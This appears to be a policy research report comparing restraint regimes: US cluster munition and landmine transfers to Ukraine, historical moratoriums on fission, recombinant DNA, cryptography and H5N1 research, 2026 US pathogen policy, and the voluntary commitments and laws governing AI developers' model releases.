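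### The 1 percent limit on cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and releases dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Some fail to explode and can kill anyone who disturbs them. Since at least 2010, Congress's annual appropriations acts have barred the United States from transferring cluster munitions that leave more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments". The buyer must also agree to use the munitions only against clearly defined military targets, and not where civilians are known to be present.

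On 7 July 2023, the Biden administration announced that it would send cluster munitions to Ukraine. No cluster munition in the American inventory met the 1 percent standard that year, according to retired army lawyer Brian Cox's article for the Lieber Institute, *The Biden Administration's Decision to Transfer Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2023).

The 1 percent limit has no waiver clause of its own, as the Washington Post reported, but the president could override it, as Cox argues, under section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961. That section lets the president give aid to a foreign government "without regard to" other laws, including appropriations acts, if he determines that the aid is important to American security interests. It covers the shells because they came from American stocks as military aid.

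Cox shows only that Biden had this power. The evidence that he used it is a White House official's statement to The Washington Post that Biden would rely on the Foreign Assistance Act. No court has ruled on whether a general power from 1961 overrides a specific limit that Congress has re-enacted many times. Congress had a chance to object the week after the announcement, but the House of Representatives voted 276 to 147 against an amendment that would have blocked the transfers.

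Section 614, which was used for the cluster munitions, requires the president to determine that American security justifies the aid and to notify Congress in writing. The landmine exception seems to have needed only Biden's approval. The stricter procedure did not lead to fewer transfers, however. Human Rights Watch counted eight announcements of cluster munition transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, and two of antipersonnel mine transfers.

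### How many bomblets fail

Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's head of policy, promised that the United States would send only shells with a failure rate of 2.35 percent or less. He based this figure on five sets of tests between 1998 and 2020, which the Pentagon did not publish. Even if the figure is correct, it is more than twice the legal limit.

Other estimates are much higher. The main shell sent to Ukraine was reportedly the M864, a 155 mm artillery round with 72 bomblets. The Washington Post cited an older Pentagon estimate of a 6 percent failure rate for it. The New York Times reported that the bomblets were of an older type known to fail at a rate of 14 percent or more. A separate Congressional Research Service report noted that clearance specialists had frequently found rates of 10 to 30 percent in the field.

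The United States has not said how many shells it sent. For an illustrative 10,000 M864 shells, which would release 720,000 bomblets, the different rates give these results:

| Failure rate | Unexploded bomblets per shell | Unexploded bomblets from 10,000 shells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (legal limit) | 0.7 | 7,200 |
| 2.35 percent (Pentagon's claim in 2023) | 1.7 | 16,920 |
| 6 percent (older Pentagon estimate) | 4.3 | 43,200 |
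| 14 percent (New York Times) | 10.1 | 100,800 |

An older shell of the same calibre, the M483A1, holds 88 bomblets. At 14 percent, 10,000 of those would leave 123,200 unexploded.

Bomblets can fail more often in battle than in tests. They need a firm blow to go off, and mud, snow and thick vegetation soften the impact. Their components also deteriorate with age. The legal limit of a 1 percent failure rate applies in all the conditions in which an army intends to use the weapon, so a low rate on a dry test range would not be enough.

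An earlier American export shows that a certified rate can be unreliable. The CBU-105, a guided cluster bomb, was supposed to meet the 1 percent standard, and the United States agreed in 2013 to sell 1,300 of them to Saudi Arabia. Human Rights Watch later found unexploded submunitions from these bombs in Yemen, which Saudi Arabia and its partners had been bombing since 2015. In 2016, the United States suspended deliveries of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia, and the manufacturer, Textron, stopped making the bomb.

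The comparison with Russia also depends on the U.S. failure rate. Kahl put the rate for Russian cluster munitions at 30 to 40 percent. A Russian bomblet would therefore be about 13 to 17 times as likely to leave a dud as a U.S. one if the U.S. rate is 2.35 percent, but only two to three times as likely if it is 14 percent.

### Ukraine's assurances

Ukraine gave the United States written assurances about the cluster munitions. The governments did not publish the signed text, but Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, listed its commitments on the day of the announcement. Ukraine would:

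- use the munitions only within its internationally recognised borders, and not on Russian territory;
- not use them in cities;
- record where it used them;
- give those areas priority for demining after it had recaptured them;
- report to its partners on how it used the munitions and how well they worked.

The promise about cities is narrower than the assurance that Congress had written into the export law, because it leaves out villages, where civilians also normally live. Section 614 allowed the president to set aside this condition along with the 1 percent limit.

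Outsiders can check very little about whether Ukraine has kept its assurances. Two weeks after the announcement, White House spokesman John Kirby said that Ukraine was using the munitions appropriately and effectively. Ukraine's records of where it fired them are not public, so independent researchers cannot compare those records with where duds are found. Russian officials have accused Ukraine of firing cluster munitions into Russia's Belgorod region, but Ukraine also had Soviet-made stocks, so these claims would not prove a breach of the assurances even if true.

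The clearest test came in June 2024. Russia's defence ministry said that an American-supplied missile carrying bomblets had killed four people at a beach near Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, and that Russian air defences had hit the missile in flight. The strike did not break the territorial promise, because Crimea lies within Ukraine's recognised borders. Ukraine may not have broken the promise about cities either, if the missile was aimed at a military site and Russian fire diverted it.

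The assurances for landmines are even less precise. Unnamed American officials said that Ukraine had promised not to use the mines in densely populated areas. Human Rights Watch noted in December 2024 that Ukraine itself had not explained how it intended to use them.

Ukraine's earlier conduct was a reason to ask for more detail. Human Rights Watch had documented Ukrainian use of antipersonnel mines in and around Izium in 2022, when Russian forces held the city, and found that the mines had injured civilians. Ukraine said it would investigate. In *On the US decision to transfer anti-personnel mines to Ukraine*, ULAG, a Ukrainian legal group, welcomed the promise on populated areas but complained that the authorities had still not published the results.

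The United States sent the weapons in instalments, so it could have made each delivery depend on how Ukraine had used the previous one. It did not publicly suspend any shipment over a broken assurance. Ukraine may have kept its assurances, but this is difficult to know without published records.

### Arguments over the transfers

Supporters justified the transfers first by military need. In July 2023 Ukraine was attacking fortified Russian lines and running short of ordinary artillery shells, and Biden presented the cluster munitions as a stopgap until factories could make more shells. Sullivan acknowledged that duds endangered civilians but argued that civilians would suffer more if Russian troops overran Ukrainian positions. By November 2024 Russia was attacking with small groups of soldiers on foot, and Austin said that Ukraine needed mines to slow them down.

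Some critics doubt that mines are much use in modern war. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, told The Washington Post that the United States faces no military threat for which they are useful on balance (*Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, Daily Herald). American commanders were reluctant to use them in the 1991 Gulf War, partly because the mines would have hindered their own advance. These objections apply less to Ukraine, which in late 2024 was mostly trying to hold ground.

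A better objection is that the treaty bans mines under all circumstances. Its drafters knew that armies find mines useful. If the treaty made an exception for military need, almost any state at war, including Russia, could claim it, and the ban would have little effect.

The administration also argued that it was sending a less harmful version of each weapon. The Washington Times (2020) reported the Pentagon's claim that an American antipersonnel mine has a 6 in 1 million chance of remaining active after its set period. At that rate, fewer than one of the 117,634 self-destructing mines the United States scattered over Kuwait and Iraq in 1991 would have stayed active.

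Landmine Monitor argues that many such mines will still fail to self-destruct and will need clearing. Both claims can be true, because a mine whose timer fails but whose battery has run down is no longer active by the Pentagon's definition, yet it still contains explosives and a sensitive fuse. A deminer cannot tell from the outside whether it is safe. If the Pentagon's figure is accurate, a child is unlikely to step on a live mine years later. The figure is of little use for estimating the cost of clearing a field or the danger to civilians in the hours before a mine destroys itself.

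The age of the mines is also a concern. A Pentagon official said in 2014 that the stock would start to become unusable in about ten years as its batteries decayed. The United States therefore gave Ukraine mines nearing the end of their useful life. It gave up little by doing so, and the mines' age made the original test results a less reliable guide to how they would behave.

Finally, supporters pointed out that Russia was already using worse weapons on a far larger scale, an argument that AI developers also make about models their rivals have released. Russia has used cluster munitions throughout the war and has used antipersonnel mines extensively since 2022, including many that do not self-destruct. Deminers will have to clear large parts of Ukraine whatever the United States does.

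The argument is strongest where Ukraine fires into land that Russia has already mined, because a few more duds may add only modestly to the work of clearing it. In a previously clean field, the first American mine or bomblet creates a new hazard, which Russia's conduct elsewhere does not reduce. Ukraine's government can reasonably claim the right to accept this risk on its own territory to avoid occupation, but it is still bound by its promise to the other members of the Mine Ban Treaty.

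### Exports by other states outside the treaties

Landmine Monitor's annual reports have listed the United States among nine states outside the treaty with formal moratoriums on exporting antipersonnel mines. The others are China, India, Israel, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia, Singapore and South Korea. Several other former exporters, including Cuba and Vietnam, have declared that they no longer sell these mines. Since the mid-1990s, the known trade has consisted mostly of small, secret transfers.

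This is an impressive record for states with no treaty obligation to stop, but the moratoriums vary in strength. Those that China and Russia declared in the 1990s covered only certain kinds of mine, such as those without a self-destruct mechanism. Enforcement of some moratoriums is also doubtful. Iran said it stopped exports in 1997, but Iranian mines have since turned up abroad. In 2019 and 2020, Russian-made mines appeared around Tripoli, where Russian mercenaries were fighting on one side of Libya's civil war.

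Giving up exports also became easier as the number of possible customers fell. More than 160 states promised not to acquire the mines, and 94 have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. An exporter outside the treaty had few lawful buyers left and could expect public criticism for supplying them.

States outside the cluster munitions convention have shown less restraint. Singapore declared an indefinite export moratorium in 2008, but few others followed. Saudi Arabia used Brazilian cluster rockets and American cluster bombs in Yemen, and neither Brazil nor the United States had joined the convention. The convention is newer than the Mine Ban Treaty and has about 50 fewer parties. Many large armies still treat cluster munitions as an ordinary part of their artillery, so exporters would lose more customers by stopping sales.

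### The withdrawals and their causes

Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first state to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then gave notice on 27 June that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, which no state had left before. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the last of the five withdrawals was complete in February 2026.

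American policy probably had some influence. Human Rights Watch reported that members of parliament in Estonia and Finland proposed starting to withdraw from the mine ban treaty in light of the decision to send mines to Ukraine. It also argued that the American cluster munition transfers helped create the conditions for the Lithuanian parliament's vote in July 2024 to leave the cluster munitions convention. Human Rights Watch helped to found the campaign against landmines and opposed the transfers, so it had a reason to stress their consequences. But the transfers still made it awkward for the United States to criticise an ally that wanted the same weapons.

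Russia's war is a much stronger explanation. All five states border Russia and cited the Russian threat when they withdrew. Officials from at least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern about the American landmine transfer, and none of those countries has withdrawn. If the American example had been the main cause, states farther from Russia would probably have withdrawn too.

Ukraine's violations also began before the transfers. It had used antipersonnel mines around Izium two years earlier and was making its own before the American ones arrived. Human Rights Watch now reports that Ukraine has acquired, produced and used newly assembled mines, including types that drones deliver. The United States added factory-made mines that Ukraine could scatter quickly by artillery, and the public approval of Ukraine's most important ally.

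The global casualty figures show even less connection to the American transfers to Ukraine. Landmine Monitor's 2026 report counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 by landmines and other explosives left over from war, 10 percent more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020. Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, had 1,891 of these casualties. Syria had 1,602, as people returned to contaminated land after the fall of the Assad government. These two countries account for half of the total, and the transfers affected neither.

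The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) lists 275 casualties in Ukraine for 2025. The final number may be much higher, since the same count lists only 745 for Myanmar. The count also does not separate casualties caused by Russian weapons from those caused by Ukrainian or American ones, so nobody can yet say how many people the transferred mines and bomblets have hurt.

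The withdrawals may eventually matter more for exports than the American exception did. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from domestic manufacturers, and its officials have raised the possibility of exporting them to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The planned purchase is more than two and a half times what the United States exported between 1969 and 1992. Finland plans to begin producing one million mines in 2028. Poland could now lawfully sell mines to Finland or the Baltic states, because all of these countries have left the treaty. If Poland supplied Ukraine, it would put Ukraine in breach of the treaty again, as the United States did in 2024.

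## Research results published by people outside a moratorium

Nobody can take back a published result, so a single group outside an agreement to withhold it can defeat the agreement by publishing it. The more groups that could make the same discovery, the more likely it is that one of them will publish.

Scientists have tried to hold back results, notably on nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, cryptography and H5N1 influenza. None of these efforts began with a law requiring every researcher to take part. Their success depended largely on whether researchers who had not joined needed something, such as a grant or publication in a journal, from an institution willing to enforce the restraint.

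### Nuclear fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. If an atom split by one neutron released more than one new neutron, those could split further atoms, and the process might power a reactor or a bomb. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only among themselves, but his British colleagues thought his chain reaction would not work and disliked the secrecy. When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, nobody knew whether each fission released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going.

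Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, identifies only two groups that were running experiments on nuclear chain reactions. Szilard worked with Enrico Fermi in the group at Columbia University, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie led the group in Paris.

On 2 February Szilard warned Joliot-Curie by letter that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. He added that physicists in New York were considering whether to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Fermi, who had answered Szilard's first proposal of secrecy with "Nuts!", wrote to Paris two days later and did not mention the idea. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March the French group reported in Nature that fission releases neutrons.

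The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the Physical Review, the main American physics journal, and then asked it to delay printing them. Fermi disliked this but accepted the majority's view.

Szilard and his friends quickly recruited others. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold its future results. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft supported the plan, and the organisers expected Nature and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that physicists could keep anything important from military experts. Under the plan, authors would still submit their papers so that the journals could establish who had made each discovery first, but they would share manuscripts only among cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark.

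The organisers still needed the French to agree, and on 31 March they cabled the proposal to Paris. Joliot-Curie's group replied that it was very reasonable but came too late, and on 7 April it sent Nature an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5. The Columbia group gave up on the moratorium and released its own papers.

Joliot-Curie had several reasons to refuse. He believed in open science and thought that an atomic bomb was many years away. He also expected someone else to break the agreement, in which case his group would lose the credit and perhaps the money it needed to develop nuclear power. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the plan, and a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Carnegie group had already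 made the French discovery, so it no longer seemed to be a secret.

Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributes the French physicists' refusal to one letter in the Physical Review, sent in before all the Americans had joined the moratorium. Weart's account is more convincing, because the French physicists themselves later recalled several reasons that would have applied even without the letter.

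The French estimate appeared on 22 April and persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, physicists separately alerted the education ministry and the War Office.

After war began in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States mostly kept publishing. The American government would not intervene. At a meeting of its uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

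A few physicists withheld their results. Szilard held back a paper on reactors, and Columbia persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work as a moderator in one. German physicists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war, although some historians argue that Germany would have rejected carbon anyway because of the cost of purifying it.

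In June 1940 the Physical Review printed a letter by two Berkeley physicists who had not realised that their work pointed towards a new material for bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, was chairing a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. He had asked journal editors to send it every paper on fission before printing, which was a better method than relying on each author's judgement.

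The members of Breit's committee read the papers by mail, cleared the harmless ones and withheld the rest, showing those only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any law or government involvement.

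The scheme spread to other subjects. TIME reported that the academy and the council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, and that the Physical Review had shrunk from two issues a month to one. The journal printed many of the withheld papers in April 1946, including those on the discovery of plutonium (APS News, 2024).

Breit succeeded partly because an author who disagreed with him still needed a journal, and nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor, John Tate of the Physical Review. The war also helped, because Germany was defeating France and American physicists no longer had to worry that Joliot-Curie would publish first. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

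In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission, guessed that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. They worried that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. Nobody could enforce the request, but there is no well-documented case of a laboratory ignoring it.

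The pause ended in February 1975, when about 140 scientists met in Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, released them on 23 June 1976, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security, the highest of which required isolated rooms with negative air pressure, so that air flowed in but not out. They also required researchers to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

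The guidelines were conditions attached to grants. The first version bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). A committee of federal agencies soon extended them to research that other parts of the government paid for, but they still did not bind companies that paid for their own research.

Many people expected Congress to close this gap. Two environmental groups, NRDC and EDF, petitioned for rules that would cover everyone, including private corporations. *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* told universities that one bill would set a precedent by requiring researchers to register projects in advance, whether publicly or privately funded. Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near consensus that some federal law would come, and TIME's *Doomsday* predicted that it would cover industry laboratories.

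Congress passed none of the bills. Many biologists, including some who had called for caution in 1974, now lobbied against a law. New evidence suggested that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Supporters of legislation also disagreed about whether it should override stricter local rules. The question mattered because Cambridge, Massachusetts, had just persuaded Harvard and MIT to halt some experiments while a citizens' board reviewed them. The city let the work resume in February 1977, under standards slightly stricter than NIH's.

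Many companies followed the guidelines anyway. They set up biosafety committees, registered them with NIH, and sent projects to its advisory committee for approval. In 1980 NIH added a procedure that protected trade secrets in these voluntary submissions.

The companies had good commercial reasons to follow the NIH guidelines. Compliance weakened the case for a law. They would need the Food and Drug Administration to approve any drugs they made, and could expect it to ask whether they had followed accepted safety rules. They also worked closely with university scientists, who had to follow the guidelines. A company that had ignored the guidelines would have found it harder to defend itself in court if a worker or neighbour fell ill, so its insurers also had a reason to want compliance. Compliance also became cheaper because NIH repeatedly relaxed the rules from 1978 as fears about the research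 faded.

The extent of this compliance is uncertain because companies decided what to report. In 1986 journalists learned that a California firm, Advanced Genetic Sciences, had tested modified bacteria on trees on its roof without permission. The Environmental Protection Agency used its authority under pesticide law, which covered the bacteria, to fine the firm and suspend its permit for a planned field trial.

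NIH had similar power over academics. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unapproved genetic treatment on patients in Italy and Israel in 1980, NIH had no authority over the foreign hospitals, but it penalised him through his American grants. Britain regulated laboratories more directly, with a safety law that from 1978 required all of them, public or private, to notify the authorities of genetic manipulation.

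The American guidelines still depend on grants. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would also cover natural pathogens and toxins. The new rules would again be a condition of NIH awards and apply only to institutions NIH supports (NIH, 2026).

### Cryptography

In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish powerful new encryption methods. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes codes for the American government and breaks those of other countries, wanted more restraint than the researchers did. It feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or would discover that it was already reading their messages.

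The NSA's first attempts to control cryptographic research had little success. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that the agency claimed in 1975 that it alone could fund such research. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic science, rejected the claim. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned an engineering society that papers at its next symposium might break arms-export law. The society went ahead, although professors presented some of their students' papers to ensure legal backing from their universities.

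The Patent Office then imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, one of them by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee. It withdrew both orders after protests.

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the group considered but rejected compulsory review of papers. The members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

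The group proposed such a system in 1981. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency would return them promptly with any requests for changes, deletions or delays, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers would have to take part or accept the result.

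Davida, the only member to dissent, opposed any restraint. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that voluntary review would be a first step towards compulsory review, and that the NSA would cite the group's report to justify controls.

Participation was quite high at first. Wallerstein counts about 46 papers submitted by 1982, in a field of a few dozen researchers that published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA thought only two of them affected national security, and it settled both cases with the authors. But it worried that a major breakthrough might reach print before it could object, especially as commercial interest drew more people into the field.

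The NSF could have made review compulsory for the researchers it funded. In December 1980 it attached a clause to one grant that required the researcher to submit potentially classifiable results and wait up to 60 days before publishing. MIT, which already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA voluntarily, objected to the clause, and the NSF agreed on different wording for the next grant. The NSF also said it expected the government to classify basic research only very rarely.

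By 1984 Pierce thought the voluntary system had failed, and he proposed a law allowing limited review before publication. Congress did not pass such a law. The government also had arms-export regulations, but the Justice Department had concluded in an internal memorandum that using them to restrain publication was unconstitutional.

Outsiders became harder to stop as the field of cryptography grew. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle. Someone passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it online. Two years later Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that strongly encrypted email, and copies soon spread abroad.

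It is unclear whether the United States was worse off as a result. Banks and other businesses needed strong encryption, and open criticism helped expose weak designs. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes a 1982 academy review, which concluded that a policy of security through secrecy would discourage research and eventually harm American security.

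### H5N1 influenza

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human influenza. NIH had funded both groups. Fouchier submitted his paper to Science and Kawaoka his to Nature.

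In December 2011 a panel that advises the American government on biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The journals held the papers while officials looked, without success, for a way to give the full versions to researchers with a good reason to see them. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication. The American panel reviewed revised manuscripts in March and changed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Nature published in May and Science in June.

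The Dutch government used a stronger measure, requiring Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to Science. He objected but applied, and the government granted the licence.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers also announced a 60-day moratorium on the experiments themselves, and they later extended it to a year. It was not binding, but the signatories included most of the leading groups in the field. When they ended it in January 2013, they advised US-funded laboratories to wait until the US government had set its conditions.

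In October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous pathogens at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It could only ask privately funded researchers to join the pause. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and began to review proposals case by case, but only those the health department might fund.

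A dispute at Boston University in 2022 showed how work could fall outside these rules. Researchers there had combined parts of two variants of the virus that causes covid-19, and NIH officials complained that the university had not consulted them. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself, and that its own biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved them.

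### American policy on dangerous pathogens in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful in ways such as helping it spread or resist treatment. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that he also asked for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

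The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, made the funding ban permanent. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, a virologist's commentary for a group that campaigns against such work, reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. But a footnote to the policy concedes that stopping privately funded research will require a new statute. For now, a laboratory's duties depend on its links to federal money:

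- If federal money would pay for the research, the ban applies. Borderline projects go to an independent review body, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.
- If private money pays but the institution receives federal funds for other work in the life sciences, it must look for such research and report it to its main federal funder every year. The government strongly encourages it to stop the research but does not require this.
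- If the institution receives no federal funds, the government encourages it to adopt equivalent oversight. A refusal may count against it if it later applies for federal money.

A company that never seeks federal money can therefore ignore the policy. The company is still subject to the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires any laboratory, public or private, to register before holding listed pathogens. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill before the U.S. Senate, would not change this, because its new review board would oversee only federally funded research.

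The policy gives journals a smaller role than they had in 2012, suggesting only that editors "could consider" stricter review of risky papers. Companies that make DNA to order may be more effective gatekeepers, because many privately funded laboratories also buy from them. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) calls these companies the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists. Under a federal standard due on 13 October 2026, they were to start screening orders for what a sequence does, not just for its resemblance to listed pathogens. Eleven days before, the government had still not issued the guidance it promised.

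Some scientists think the funding ban goes too far. W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the Baltimore Sun in August 2026 that the United States needs gain-of-function research to fight future pandemics. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson (2026) replies that they confuse ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind and challenges them to name a test, drug or vaccine that the dangerous kind has helped to develop.

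### Why some outsiders complied

Breit's committee could keep a paper out of American journals, and NIH could withdraw a grant. Szilard had no similar power over Joliot-Curie. Nature might have refused the French group's second paper if the British part of the plan had been ready in time, but the group could then have submitted it to a French journal.

An institution that can restrict publication must also be willing to do so. The NSF could have made secrecy a condition of its cryptography grants but mostly chose not to. Science and Nature could have rejected the influenza papers, but they delayed them for several months and then printed them in full once the advisory panel had dropped its objections.

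The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA is the clearest exception, because it held even though no journal or funder enforced it. The influenza moratorium of 2012 was similar, but many of its signatories depended on NIH and had reason to avoid a confrontation with it. Both pauses were temporary, and both came from the scientists best able to do the experiments. A laboratory that waited lost little while its main rivals were also waiting, and in such small fields colleagues would probably have noticed a violation. Szilard, by contrast, asked Joliot-Curie to stay silent "until further notice", which could have hurt Joliot-Curie's reputation and funding.

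Peer pressure can therefore sustain a short pause among a few laboratories. The 1974 pause does not show that peer pressure could sustain a longer one, since it ended before companies had much money at stake in the technique. Even a determined journal or funder has little power over people who can do without it. Gilmore did not need a journal to publish Merkle's paper, and Boston University did not need a federal grant for its coronavirus experiments.

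## What AI developers have signed and how well they have kept it

AI developers mostly pay for their own research and release models through their own websites, so no funder or journal editor can stop them from releasing a dangerous model. The restraints on them come from promises they have made since 2023 and a few recent laws.

| Instrument | Date | Who signed, or whom it covers | What it says about release | Legal force |
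|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023, with later signatories | 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Test models before release and report on their abilities | Voluntary |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu | Do not deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's own limits | Voluntary |
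| Chinese AI Safety Commitments | December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu | Test models for dangers; no limit that rules out release | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Any company that supplies such a model in the EU | Assess and reduce serious risks; regulators can restrict or withdraw a model | Binding, with fines |
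| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | 26 companies at first; xAI signed one chapter and Meta refused | Go ahead only if the company judges the risks acceptable | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Publish safety rules, and a report with each new model | Binding, with fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Publish safety rules and report incidents | Binding, with fines |
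| Illinois's SB 315 | 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Disclosure | Binding once in force |
| White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls and outside audits; no stated condition for release | Voluntary |

### What the voluntary commitments promise

Seven companies made the first White House commitments in July 2023, and nine more joined over the following year. They promised to test new models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, using outside experts as well as their own staff. They also promised to protect unreleased weights from theft and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. They did not promise to withhold a model that did badly in the tests. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than OpenAI's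 GPT-4 and the other best models of mid-2023.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Each company agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, written rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The framework had to include capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company would add safeguards or stop. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. This is the clearest promise to hold a model back in any of the voluntary texts. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that sets them high gives up very little.

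The Chinese commitments came from the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close links to the government. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open about their work. The text resembles the Seoul commitments but has no equivalent of the promise not to deploy. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed both. Two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, while DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent did not. No Chinese company signed either White House text.

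The Joint Commitment of September 2026 followed a meeting between President Trump and the heads of six American companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that it asks companies to monitor their models' capabilities, stop the models from hacking into other systems, accept independent assessments and have a board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, were not among the six.

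### Meta, xAI and the European code

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless the models carry systemic risk.

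The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, explains how a company can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take steps such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it.

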